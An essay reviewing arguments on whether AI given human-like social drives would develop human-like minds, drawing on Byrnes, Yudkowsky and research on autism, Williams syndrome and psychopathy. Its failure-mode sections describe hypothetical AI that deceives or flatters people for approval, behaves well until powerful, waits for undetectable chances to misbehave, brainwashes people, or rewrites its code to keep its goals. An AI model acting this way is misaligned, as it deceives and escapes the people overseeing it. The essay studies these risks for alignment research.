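The psychologist Cecilia Heyes raises a deeper objection. She holds that many abilities that look like human instincts are "cognitive gadgets", which children assemble by learning from the people around them. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of her work, uses imitation as an example. An infant often watches its own hand while opening it, and so comes to associate the sight with the movement. Seeing someone else's hand open can then trigger the same movement, so imitation needs no special mechanism. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* lists language, theory of mind and even empathy as gadgets of this kind. On this view,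 agents with a strong urge to share but no human culture would have very little to share. Herrmann and colleagues would partly agree, since they expect a child who grew up outside any human culture to develop few distinctively human skills.

But Heyes's theory also includes innate drives. According to *The cultural evolution of teaching*, it has a "genetic starter kit" that makes humans unusually receptive to each other, with greater social tolerance, attention and motivation, along with better general-purpose learning and self-control. So she and Tomasello both start with an inborn social motive, but disagree about how much else is inborn. An artificial agent could also have access to human culture, by living with people or through their writing. *The SocialAI school* draws on Tomasello's theory in working towards artificial agents that could take part in a culture.

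This lets the argument hold but weakens its conclusion, because the motive would produce human-like thought only in an agent that could learn from humans. Testing whether human culture accounts for most of the effect would require comparing that agent with a control that can also learn from humans but lacks the motive.

### Kind people already exist

The argument that matters most to people who want to build safe AI doesn't depend on any theory of how intelligence evolved:

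1. Some people are compassionate and follow norms even when they have nothing to gain.
2. They became that way because innate social drives acted on a learning brain during a life among other people.
3. A sufficiently similar artificial system would develop similarly.

Conclusion: engineers could build an AI that is compassionate and follows norms.

An existence proof of this kind is powerful because we can know that something is possible without understanding how it works. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone could explain it. But the argument shows only that the idea isn't hopeless, since other people with apparently similar drives turn out cruel.

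Humphrey noticed that his chess analogy left out sympathy, a tendency to identify with a partner and partly adopt the partner's goals. A good chess player only wants to win, but sympathy tempers the selfishness of social animals. He thought morality stemmed from sympathy. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues stress that animals don't learn to cooperate from a blank slate. In mammals, birth and nursing release the hormone oxytocin, which helps a mother and her young become attached, and touch and eye contact during infancy release more. Friendships and alliances seem to have evolved from this older system.

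The argument depends on what "sufficiently similar" means. If it means similar in every respect, the third premise is true but useless, because it only means that a copy of a person would behave like a person. If it means roughly similar, chimpanzees are a problem for the premise. They have bodies and brains much like ours, nurse their young, and form alliances through grooming, but they haven't developed human morality. Any AI that engineers are likely to build will be much less like a human than a chimpanzee is.

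Researchers disagree about why humans evolved an appetite for cooperation and chimpanzees didn't. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, combine two explanations: early human adults couldn't get enough food without working together, and infants had to win care from several adults, not just their mothers. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* adds that the benefits of cooperation today can't explain the difference, because natural selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits. And if Heyes is right that people learn empathy from their culture, an artificial agent would need a human-like culture as well as human-like drives to develop a human-like mind.

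One reply is that engineers only have to copy the result of this history. A drive to help can work without having evolved over generations of hungry foragers. Byrnes's model in effect proposes that the similarities that matter are a few reward circuits, a brain that never stops learning, and suitable experience of people. That would make the phrase precise enough to test. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues likewise favour designing some parts by hand, such as a module for social learning, and letting others emerge from interaction.

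But the central circuit in Byrnes's model is still speculative. The existence of kind people therefore gives good reason to look for the relevant similarities, but little assurance that a particular design has them.

### Similar problems force similar solutions

Crows and apes are only distantly related and their brains are built very differently, yet both became good at solving problems. One explanation Shultz and Dunbar mention is that crows and parrots have so many neurons in a small forebrain that its processing power may match a primate's. Biologists call it convergence when separate lineages evolve similar traits because they face similar conditions.

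Some of those conditions may be social. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* describes research on primates and members of the crow family whose groups keep splitting up and re-forming. These animals do better on tests of impulse control and flexible behaviour than species in more stable groups. Their companions change from day to day, so they might benefit from checking who is around before they act. The paper warns, however, that life in these groups may make different, rather than greater, demands on the mind.

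The argument is that similar problems tend to produce similar abilities, even in very different brains, and that artificial agents with social drives, living among others, would face many of the same problems as social animals. If so, they should develop similar abilities, whatever their hardware.

Octopuses and their relatives are another example of convergence, since Basava and colleagues rate their behaviour as comparable in complexity to that of birds and mammals. But they evolved this complexity without much social life, and some of them eat each other. If solitary hunters can develop complex cognition, a designer can't assume that a social drive produced it in an artificial agent.

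Animals can also have similar abilities without having similar motives. Some macaque species are tolerant, while others have strict hierarchies. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* (2025) reports that the two groups differ in temperament but not much in their ability to understand others.

Shultz and Dunbar's comparisons also suggest that cleverness and some kinds of cooperation don't reliably go together in primates. Across 68 groups of related primate species, they found two clusters of behaviours that tend to occur together. One contained tool use, innovation, deception and coalitions, and was associated with larger brains. The other contained care by fathers, help with other animals' young and joint defence of territory, and the primates that scored highly on it tended to have smaller brains.

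A defender of the argument can reply that motives converge too. An animal that depends on the same partners for years does better if it cares what happens to them. Dunbar reports that endorphins, the brain's own opioids, are central to bonding in humans and other primates, and apparently in birds as well. But birds and primates may have inherited that chemistry from a common ancestor and put it to similar use, in which case an AI without it might not form the same attachments. The reply also applies only to an agent that needs its partners, and a very capable AI might not need any. Its designers could build in the motive, but then convergence would no longer be the reason to expect it.

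### What each argument would establish

Only the argument from the existence of kind people is directly about motives. If it is sound, an artificial agent could want some of the things people want and behave accordingly, so it could be human-like in the motive and behaviour senses. We can infer little from the argument about how the agent would think or develop, unless "sufficiently similar" means a close copy of a person. In that case, the argument would apply to all five senses.

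If Tomasello's argument is right, artificial agents with built-in social drives would develop in a human-like way and acquire much of the human pattern of abilities. He thinks that shared activities give children a new way of representing their own and their partner's perspectives together, so the agents' internal processing might also be human-like. The argument doesn't show that the agents would develop human-like motives, since it assumes the most important one from the start.

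The argument from the demands of social life would show only that the agents would become skilled at dealing with others, which is one part of the human pattern of abilities. If Humphrey is right about gamblers, it would also show that they would make human-like errors. The argument from convergence would show that they would develop similar abilities to ours and, where the situation leaves few good options, behave similarly. It would not show that their internal processing is similar, since a crow and an ape may solve the same problem in different ways.

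## Why might the same drives produce a very different mind?

Byrnes has spent years on the plan to give an AI human social instincts, but in *Two paths forward*, revised in January 2026, he writes that such an AI will almost definitely fall far outside the human range in at least some respects. It is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. It may think and learn far faster than people do, and its makers could give it ten times as many artificial neurons as would fit in a human brain. He also doubts that neuroscientists will work out every social circuit, and thinks it is more realistic to hope they will understand the 20% of the circuitry that produces 80% of human social behaviour.

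### Why "it is like us" isn't enough

These differences undermine the simplest argument for trusting the AI, which is that it falls within the human range in every respect, so everything we know about people also applies to it. If that were true, we could estimate how reliably it would keep promises by counting how often people do, without knowing why people keep them.

One large difference between artificial agents and people can be enough to undermine the argument that the same drives would produce a human-like mind, because nobody knows which human characteristics depend on which others. For example, kind people also get tired, grow old, need help and can't copy themselves. These features may have nothing to do with their kindness, but every kind person has them, so observing people can't show whether kindness depends on them.

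Even if an AI needs to resemble humans only in the respects that matter, identifying those respects would require a theory of how innate drives and life experience combine to produce moral intuitions. Byrnes thinks a harder argument based on such a theory would have to replace the easy one, and he compares the theory to a textbook that nobody has written yet. With it, designers could choose drives and experiences for an AI that never lived as a human does. They could also examine the AI's network and test it in a closed environment, but Byrnes doubts that these checks would be enough on their own.

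Greater intelligence won't necessarily give an artificial agent good character. Byrnes sees no obvious link between the two in people. He contrasts Emmy Noether, a great mathematician and by all appearances a good person, with the physicist William Shockley, who was also very clever but whom he despises. Even if cleverer people were kinder, he would hesitate to assume the same of minds far outside the human range.

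Without that theory, designers have to consider possible failures one at a time. Byrnes does this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, partly through a debate between a pessimist and an optimist who each voice one side of his thinking.

### Caring about the wrong beings

Sympathy Reward, the proposed reward for believing that someone the agent cares about feels good, works only if the agent recognises that someone is there. Nearly every human comes to care about their family and is indifferent to bacteria, but people differ on the cases in between. Some care about flies, and someone who thinks of bees as little machines may change their mind after reading a blog post.

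An AI with slightly different detectors, or different experience, could differ from any human in what it cares about. It might care as little about people as people care about bacteria. It might also spend resources that people need on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes's real-life example of this second error is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA.

*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* revisits an older dispute about a similar error. Bill Hibbard had proposed building a superintelligent AI that would respond to human happiness. Yudkowsky asked whether its recognition network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling person. If so, the AI might behave well during development, then fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces once it had the power. Hibbard rejected the criticism.

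Sympathy can also give an agent a motive to stop caring. Someone who sees a friend in pain feels bad, and can end that feeling by helping or by looking away. *Social drives 1* describes subtler ways to escape it, such as deciding that the sufferer is unimportant, an enemy, or really doing fine. Suppose an AI manages the care of ten thousand patients and feels bad whenever it thinks about one in pain. It could feel better by treating the pain or by reading fewer charts. Byrnes thinks people resist this temptation partly because they like to see themselves as compassionate, and partly because anxiety pulls their attention back to the problem. An AI might have sympathy but too little of that self-image or anxiety to resist.

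Optimists reply that designers have choices that parents don't. They can select the detectors, direct the AI's attention towards people, and fix its friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". Research on human cruelty suggests that the last choice could be important. Manne argues in *Humanism* that people often overstate how much cruelty comes from failing to see others as human, and that social explanations are often better. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021) similarly argue in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* that a preference for certain groups explains biases in the emotions people attribute to others. If they are right, an AI could recognise every human as human and still treat some of them badly, so good detectors wouldn't be enough. A fixed friendly setting would remove outright hostility, but the AI could still care much more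 about some friends than others.

### Pleasure against people's wishes

An AI that cared about the right beings could still do terrible things if sympathy were its only social drive. It would want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, and Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables and putting them on heroin drips. We would doubt the sanity of any person who suggested this. The AI, however, could understand perfectly well that people would hate the plan beforehand and still want to carry it out, because its reward depends on how they feel rather than on what they asked for.

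Byrnes thinks people feel a weak version of the same motive. Sympathy gives people some reason to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink, or to rescue someone from a struggle they find meaningful. He suggests sympathy also played a part in the history of lobotomies. People usually hold back because Approval Reward, which comes from other people's good opinion, leads them to respect others' preferences and take pride in following norms.

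The pessimist doubts that this restraint would last. When an agent's preferred plan is blocked, it may choose the most similar plan still available, which AI safety researchers call the "nearest unblocked strategy." An AI that wanted pleasure for everyone but also respected social norms might gradually shift those norms, perhaps unintentionally and without ever having to break one, until the heroin drip was normal.

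The optimist answers that an intelligent AI would notice where these small changes were leading, and that its respect for people would give it a reason to stop. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single powerful AI could plan ahead. The pessimist thinks this argument is inconsistent, because pride in good conduct was supposed to be safe on the grounds that it concerns how one acts now, and the optimist is now relying on it to protect the distant future. The optimist sees no contradiction, since someone can want to behave decently today and also want their life as a whole to have done some good. The pessimist agrees that people can want both, but sees no guarantee about which desire will win when they conflict.

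The optimist then makes a more formal argument. If Sympathy Reward were extremely strong, the AI would care only about pleasure, and if it were extremely weak, it would have no effect. Some strength in between should therefore matter without overwhelming everything else. The pessimist mostly accepts this, but notes that the AI might switch abruptly from one extreme to the other, with no useful range in between. And if such a range exists, nobody knows where it is.

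Byrnes concludes that, contrary to the pessimist's view, the problem is solvable in principle, but that an AI could still fail this way in practice. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safe motives don't have to resemble ours, but concedes that the same worry applies to any AI with even some long-term goals.

### Approval without deserving it

*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* recounts a story psychologists tell, in which a child whose parents punish him for stealing learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". Approval Reward allows the same confusion. An AI that wanted admiration could earn it, but it could also flatter or deceive people. The pessimist says a powerful enough AI might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could feel more adulation than any human ever has.

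How likely the same drives are to produce a very different mind depends on what triggers the reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes imagines a programmer who secretly presses a reward button after noticing a robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, and would deceive them when that worked better. Approval Reward instead responds to the agent's own thoughts. For example, someone who finds a wallet on an empty street may feel ashamed as soon as she imagines keeping it.

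The optimist adds that people can care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character, so this desire doesn't lead to manipulation. (The pessimist points out that some people write themselves into fan fiction so that their hero can compliment them, but the optimist says this is very uncommon.)

Byrnes's account of admiration suggests another possible safeguard. He thinks people start to take for granted someone who will admire them whatever they do, because little is at stake with that person any more, and so they seek approval elsewhere. An AI with the same tendency might find brainwashed fans unsatisfying. But if it could rewrite brains, it could presumably also make its fans fickle enough that their admiration still satisfied it.

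### Honesty when nobody can catch you

Shame at an imagined reaction may depend on the chance of a real one. Byrnes reports that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. The pessimist thinks he imagines being caught only because it could happen. An AI that became much cleverer and more powerful than everyone around it could think of lies nobody would ever detect, and might then stop imagining being caught.

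Norm-following may be a way for roughly equal people to keep each other in line. This view fits the fact that people sometimes behave badly when they have unchecked power or no social contact. An AI might also stop caring what people think of it, just as people don't care whether birds approve of their plans.

The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, saying he stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. This is weak evidence, since he was one man and, as the optimist admits, his power was never absolute. If people do need occasional reminders that others might catch them, the optimist hopes researchers could find the mechanism behind that need and adjust it in an AI. The pessimist suspects there are deep reasons why the need can't be removed.

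Byrnes's own honesty gives the optimist a better reply. He worries about being caught in a lie even by someone who wouldn't much mind. Yet disagreeing with people in public hardly bothers him when he is confident he is right, even if he knows it will annoy them and lower their opinion of him. If fear of disapproval were the cause, the disagreement would bother him more than the lie. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that this pride could survive a large imbalance of power. An AI that merely feared getting caught would wait to misbehave until it had a plan that couldn't fail.

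This evidence comes from the introspection of one person who has never been all-powerful. Byrnes thinks such robust motives exist but don't arise automatically. In his view, whether they develop depends on how someone comes to take pride in a virtue.

### Two routes to pride in a virtue

Byrnes illustrates this with Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On what Byrnes calls the "person-first" route, people Bob admires think knowing about wine is impressive. They are pleased with him when he talks about wine. He enjoys this, and in time he becomes proud of his knowledge.

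On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves drinking wine, and this could turn into pride in two ways. When he sees someone excited about wine, his own excitement may turn into admiration for that person, and he then becomes proud of having qualities that the people he admires would value. Alternatively, his enjoyment may mix with his sense of how others feel, so that sharing his interest seems like something they will welcome. Byrnes used to think this second mechanism involved a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes, but he now leans towards explaining it as a kind of cross-talk between thoughts. The difference matters because a very intelligent AI would soon correct a mistaken belief, while cross-talk might last.

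Byrnes trusts the desire-first route more because it gives designers better control over the result. Suppose they make an AI care about the approval of a person named Hugh. Some of the occasions when Hugh approves will involve honesty and some won't, but he will show approval in all of them. The AI will therefore tend to learn how to come across well to Hugh rather than how to become what he would want it to be. Byrnes also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because how the AI comes across helps it predict Hugh's immediate reaction. He doubts that the AI would learn honest methods first, which would let designers freeze its motives before it discovered dishonest ones.

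Byrnes's "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd" proposal relies on the desire-first route. It starts from an innate dislike of confusion, which is not a social virtue, and any capable agent has practical reasons to avoid confusion. But he thinks that in an agent with Approval Reward, the dislike can grow into pride in being honest and clear with other people, as he believes it did in him.

He also thinks compassion can develop this way. Everyone learns that it is good to have compassionate people around, and many then become proud of being compassionate themselves. An AI that never needed anyone's compassion might not learn that lesson, so this example is less reassuring than the one about confusion.

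Byrnes admits that he is still hazy on how the desire-first route works and that he may like it because it resembles his own temperament. He also compares the whole plan to a Rube Goldberg machine. The plan still has the problems of wanting approval. It has to involve real people, because the AI is supposed to share its insights with them, and an AI that wants their approval could be tempted to flatter them.

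### Taking out the nasty parts

Designers would probably want to leave out jealousy and spite, though a sense of fairness might disappear with them. In the 2026 revision of *Two paths forward*, Byrnes writes that the circuits behind compassion and schadenfreude are separable, so designers could reduce schadenfreude, possibly to zero, and increase compassion, possibly beyond the human range. He still expects side effects, though there may be workarounds, and he warns that other good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

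Sympathy can't fully replace a sense of fairness. Suppose an AI guided only by sympathy divides a budget between two hospital wards and gives one much less than its share. It will notice a problem if the patients there suffer, but not if they are comfortable and never find out. The game experiments by Hughes and colleagues are a little more encouraging, since guilt could support cooperation in Cleanup without envy. However, success in Harvest depended mainly on envious agents.

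Anger seems to help maintain norms too, because it shows what someone cares about. In a reply under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes suggests that people may sometimes punish a rule-breaker as if they were angry without feeling much anger. A spite-free AI could perhaps learn from humans how and when to do this, but a community of only spite-free AIs might never develop this behavior.

An AI with twice the normal human sympathy might help others less. Byrnes says that someone who sees one piece of litter in a park may pick it up, but someone who finds a dumpster's worth of rubbish will go to another part of the park. He suspects that people respond to others' distress in much the same way, and that the worse it makes them feel, the more tempted they are to shut the other person out.

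### When the AI learns more

An AI's values can also change because its understanding does. Suppose an AI learns early on to feel bad about anything its programmers have labelled a person in pain. Years later it meets a simulated copy of a human brain. By then it may also think about minds in terms no human has used, and the old label may not clearly apply to anything.

Designers risk one kind of mismatch if they keep updating such labels and another if they freeze them. Byrnes sees a similar dilemma about values as a whole. If designers don't lock in some values, such as that torture is bad, nobody can predict what the AI will eventually want. But locking them in would prevent moral progress and could leave the AI with rules that break down in a radically different world.

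Like new inventions, hard thinking about philosophy can be dangerous, because it can change an agent's whole picture of reality. Byrnes finds both options in each dilemma intuitively unacceptable, but if he had to choose, he would mostly let the AI keep updating and leave its values open to change. Humanity already does this, as each generation hands the future to the next without knowing what it will decide. But earlier generations had little power to make their mistakes permanent, so the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds.

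Byrnes also hopes that the AI would use its foresight to protect the values it considers important, which seems hard to reconcile with another of his arguments. An agent that only wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep wanting that, because otherwise it may never find the cure. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward doesn't give an agent the same reason to keep its goals stable. People mostly want to have the desires that their friends and heroes would admire, and if those friends admire open-mindedness, people are happy for their values to change. An AI with Approval Reward might therefore be less stubborn than one without it, but its values might also be more likely to drift.

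### What a loving home can't supply

Parents rarely think about any of this, and most children turn out reasonably well. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* explains why the same approach might fail with an AI. In a television show it describes, a starship captain pries off the lever that makes an alien ship dematerialise and takes it to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky thinks that a loving upbringing is like the lever, and that the machinery is inside the child.

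People overlook the innate machinery that lets upbringing shape children because it is always there. Upbringings vary and children vary with them, so upbringing seems to be the only cause. Yudkowsky compares this to an animal that grows thick fur in cold weather. The animal needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it must also detect the cold and respond to it. He therefore thinks unconditional kindness would be easier to program than kindness that depends on upbringing. Loving parents would not change the goals of an AI programmed to want only to make paperclips.

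Children also do more than copy what they are given. When they grow up among adults who speak a makeshift mixture of languages, they develop a full language with its own grammar. Yudkowsky concludes that humans raised in an alien culture would probably make it more human. By the same reasoning, an AI raised in a human home might make what it learned less human.

Conditional responses don't always need extra machinery. As one reader pointed out, a program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply every pair except 6 and 13. Similarly, a general learner might adapt to many kinds of home without special machinery for each. An AI might learn what its parents valued in this way, but it would still need some reason to value the same things.

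Another objection is that evolution may not have specially tailored the human reward system to produce predictable values. A commenter on *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals* recalls challenging the idea that it did, and getting no convincing evidence in reply. If fairly simple rewards and ordinary learning are enough, an AI might acquire human-like values more easily than Yudkowsky expects.

Byrnes doubts that childhood has much lasting influence on an agent that never stops learning. Children often do what their parents want while they live at home, then move to a distant city and settle into habits that suit them better. An AI would likewise eventually settle into whatever suited its innate drives and the real world. But long before then, it might do something irreversible or rewrite its own code to preserve its early desires. Its designers would therefore still need to take its childhood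 seriously.

### Do values come from culture or from reward?

All these mechanisms assume that values grow mainly out of innate rewards. Yet people from very different cultures have systematically different ideas of a good life, even though they presumably have much the same reward circuits. A reader drawing on Heyes's theory of cognitive gadgets suggested to Byrnes that children instead absorb most of their values from the people around them. The reader argued that infants seem to learn without any reward that hidden objects still exist, perhaps because everyone around them takes it for granted. If children pick up kindness in the same way, it might be sturdier than a reward-based theory would predict.

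Byrnes replied that newly hatched chicks behave as if hidden objects still exist even when they have never seen another animal, so culture may not explain that example. He also rejected the comparison with kindness, arguing that the idea of being cruel has occurred to people in every culture, so whenever people deal with each other they choose between kindness and cruelty according to what they want. In his view, people imitate others because they want something the other person has or because they admire that person, and admiration is itself a social drive.

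The reader largely conceded, but maintained that culture might still shape which social drives people end up with. Beren Millidge challenges Byrnes on different grounds, arguing that empathy needs no special evolved ability because the brain naturally applies what it has learned about its own feelings to other people. Byrnes answers in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta.

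Culture and reward may also be parts of one process. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that theorists of cultural evolution have said little about reinforcement, and links the spread of norms to approval and disapproval. On that account, culture determines which actions people praise, and the praise works because people find it rewarding. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a more specialised "norm system", a set of psychological mechanisms for learning local rules, obeying them and punishing those who don't. The rules would come from the culture, but an AI might need some version of those mechanisms to treat the rules as more than facts about human behaviour.

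The failures designers should worry about most depend on how much culture shapes our values. If culture supplies most of our values, an AI could make up for some missing or badly copied circuits by learning from the people it lives among. But its values would then depend heavily on who it learned from, and an AI that spent most of its time with other AIs might absorb a culture that was no longer human.

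## What do unusual drives or upbringings do in humans and animals?

If values grow mainly out of innate rewards, people with unusual social drives should develop unusual minds even in ordinary families, whereas if people absorb most of their values from their culture, an unusual upbringing should matter more. Researchers can't alter children's drives to test this, but people already differ in their drives, and some have had extraordinary childhoods. Animals that people have raised or bred provide more comparisons.

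| | Ordinary human upbringing | Very different upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical human drives** | Most people | Children in Romanian institutions; deaf children with no sign language to learn |
| **Different drives** | People with Williams syndrome; people with strong psychopathic traits; autistic people, on one disputed theory; apes and wolves in human care | Apes that grow up with their own mothers |

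Most people are in the top-left group, with typical drives and a typical upbringing, and the other three groups are compared with them. An AI with imperfectly copied drives that learned mostly from videos would belong in the bottom-right group, with unusual drives and an unusual upbringing, for which there is the least human evidence.

These comparisons are much rougher than an experiment. All the people and animals in the table have mammalian brains, so they can't show what a drive would do in a learner built on other principles. The drive is also rarely the only difference. A gene that affects sociability may also affect intelligence, and a neglected child lacks conversation and toys as well as affection.

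### Autism and the social motivation theory

Chevallier, Kohls and colleagues (2012), in *The Social Motivation Theory of Autism*, proposed that autistic people have less of the motivation that draws most infants towards others. This motivation makes people notice faces and voices before other things, enjoy company, and work at keeping relationships going, for instance through flattery. On this theory, an infant who finds faces less compelling looks at them less, gets less practice with people, and so becomes less skilled at working out what others think. On the rival account, infants first find people hard to understand and then gradually lose interest in them.

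If the theory is right, autistic people could serve as a rough control group for the effects of a social drive. Several findings fit the theory. Infants who are later diagnosed with autism differ in their attention to people from about six months. Many autistic people can work out what someone else falsely believes, so difficulty with theory of mind can't be what all autistic people share. Some autistic adults don't look ahead to where a mistaken person is about to search, but they do as well as other adults when the experimenter asks what that person believes. They seem to be able to work out other people's beliefs but not to do it spontaneously.

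This evidence has gaps. Chevallier and colleagues say that low social motivation is nearly universal among autistic people, but they note that clinicians diagnose autism partly by it, which makes the finding partly circular. At the time, nobody had given very young infants suitable tests of theory of mind, so differences in understanding other minds could have appeared as early as differences in social motivation.

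The theory also concerns only one social drive, the desire for company and cooperation. Autistic children respond to separation from their parents much as other children do, and many autistic adults want romantic relationships. Chevallier and colleagues conclude that this drive is separate from attachment and sexual interest and has a different evolutionary origin. A designer who copied one of these drives into an AI couldn't assume that the AI would also have the others.

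In *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*, Jaswal and Akhtar (2018) reject the assumption that unusual behaviour reveals a lack of social interest. Many autistic people say they want friends but find it hard to connect. Some avoid eye contact because it is painful or distracting, and one explained, "I can hear a person better if I don't look at their face." Cultures also differ in how parents interact with babies. Among the Gusii of Kenya, mothers mostly touch their ten-month-olds, while suburban American mothers mostly look at theirs, yet nobody concludes that the Gusii are less interested in their children.

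Among parents of toddlers who were later diagnosed with autism, 82% said their child didn't point to share an interest, and 72% said their child didn't point to ask for things either. The second figure casts doubt on what researchers often say, that autistic children point to get things but not to share an interest, which would suggest a missing motive. Jaswal and Akhtar think that many of these children have trouble with the movement itself. They add that a mistaken belief about someone's motives can come true, because adults who decide that a child doesn't want company may offer less of it, and the child may eventually stop trying.

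In *Autistics appear different, but also are different, and this should be valued*, Michelle Dawson, who is autistic, and Tyler Cowen agree that unusual behaviour needn't mean low social motivation, but object to the idea that autistic people's social interest must be typical underneath. They think this idea treats typical sociability as an ideal and distracts from real differences in autistic thinking and interests, which deserve to be valued.

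Brain research hasn't settled whether autistic people have a weak social drive. *Reward processing differences in autism* (Unruh and Mosconi, 2026) describes a pooled analysis in which autistic people had less activity than others in some reward areas while waiting for a social reward, but more activity in several reward areas while looking at one. Objects connected with their special interests also produced stronger responses. A general shift in what people find rewarding would fit these results about as well as a weak social drive. Chevallier and colleagues had hoped that the hormone oxytocin might help by making social signals stand out, but *Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* reports that several studies found no effect or a negative one.

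### Misunderstanding in both directions

In *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012), the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, describes a "double empathy problem", in which two people with very different ways of experiencing the world fail to understand each other. He questions whether the difficulty lies inside autistic people at all. Non-autistic people misread autistic people too, but they rarely notice because most people they meet are like themselves. Milton suggests that many autistic people understand non-autistic society better than non-autistic people understand them, because they have to live in it.

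In an early experiment that supported him, 72 people passed a story along chains, as in the game of telephone. All-autistic chains preserved as many details as all-non-autistic chains, while mixed chains lost them faster. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 311 people at three sites. Autistic chains again did about as well as non-autistic ones overall, although they lost details of a fictional story slightly faster. This time, mixed chains did just as well. The larger study therefore supports the claim that autistic people communicate effectively with each other, but not the claim that communication breaks down between the two groups. Its participants varied more in age, gender and ethnicity, which may have hidden the effect of mixing.

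Experiments differ on how people feel about the interaction. Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, had 143 people build towers in groups of four. All-autistic groups found the task friendlier and more enjoyable than mixed groups did. In the chain experiment, rapport was highest among non-autistic people and not clearly higher in autistic chains than in mixed ones.

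Researchers also dispute the idea itself. Livingston and colleagues argue in *The double empathy problem* (2024) that researchers define it poorly and confuse it with other concepts. Bollen and van Grunsven call it an urgently needed alternative to mainstream autism research in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*.

Researchers disagree about whether autistic people have a weaker social drive, so autism is poor evidence about what a weaker drive does. It is a better reason to be careful about inferring motives from behaviour, even within one species.

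### Williams syndrome

The difference in sociability is much clearer in Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that affects about one in 7,500 people. It results from the loss of 25 to 28 genes on one copy of chromosome 7. Many people with the syndrome are exceptionally friendly and happily approach strangers. *Social Phenotypes of Autism Spectrum Disorders and Williams Syndrome* describes a comparison in which parents rated people with Williams syndrome as more sociable than autistic people, people with Down syndrome and typically developing people.

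People with Williams syndrome have a strong social drive but uneven social abilities, which suggests that the drive alone is not enough to produce social understanding. They generally recognise and imitate emotional expressions well, but most studies find that they have trouble understanding that someone else can hold a false belief. Most people look at another person's eyes sooner and more readily than at the mouth, but *Williams syndrome: reduced orienting to other's eyes in a hypersocial phenotype* found no such preference in 37 people with the condition. Children with Williams syndrome also find it hard to keep friends, and *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* suggests that standing too close and sharing few interests with their peers may be among the reasons.

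The social drive of children with Williams syndrome seems to affect how they treat others. When an experimenter pretended to have hurt her knee, they comforted her more than typically developing children did. But they helped less when she asked for help folding up a toy tunnel, which takes more planning and coordination.

In *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness*, Foti, Costanzo and colleagues (2024) gave 17 people with Williams syndrome and 20 six-year-olds each six sweets to keep or share with an absent person. Both groups gave similar amounts at first. After watching an adult give sweets away, the people with Williams syndrome gave more, many of them over half, while the six-year-olds gave less.

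In another game, participants could accept an unequal split of treats or leave both players with nothing. Foti and colleagues expected very sociable people to accept one treat when a partner got four, but the sociable participants refused, as the six-year-olds did. Both groups accepted the split when it favoured them. Despite their stronger liking for people, the sociable participants showed envy but no guilt, in terms of the rewards that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents.

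Foti and colleagues conclude that social motivation is enough to produce generous sharing. That goes too far, because the participants with Williams syndrome were 22 years old on average. Although the two groups had similar mental ages, these participants had had many more years to learn that adults approve of generosity.

Most people with Williams syndrome also have an intellectual disability, which could explain some of their difficulty with false beliefs. They also vary a great deal. *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* (Katsarou and Kyvrakidou, 2026) reviewed nine studies and found autistic traits in some people with the syndrome, so it is a mistake to treat Williams syndrome and autism as opposites. Still, a strong desire for company doesn't guarantee social understanding.

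### Psychopathy

People with strong psychopathic traits seem to have nearly the opposite combination, understanding others well but caring little about them. These traits include shallow emotion, lack of remorse and disregard for others. They vary by degree, and many people who have them never commit a crime, but most of the research is on prisoners.

In 1996 James Blair and colleagues gave prisoners stories about lies, bluffs and misunderstandings. Those with strong psychopathic traits explained the characters' thoughts as well as other prisoners did. In later work, people with these traits had weaker bodily reactions to pictures of people in distress. These findings are the clearest human evidence that theory of mind can develop without the usual concern for others.

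People with psychopathy may not understand others in a wholly typical way, though. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy as they watched films of hands caressing, hurting or rejecting each other. Brain areas involved in a person's own touch and emotion responded less in the offenders than in other people. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. In 2018 Lindsey Drayton and colleagues found that prisoners with psychopathy could take another person's point of view on purpose but did so less automatically. Sympathy may therefore depend partly on what prompts someone to imagine another person's feelings. Byrnes gives attention a similar role in his model, although neither experiment tests the circuit he proposes.

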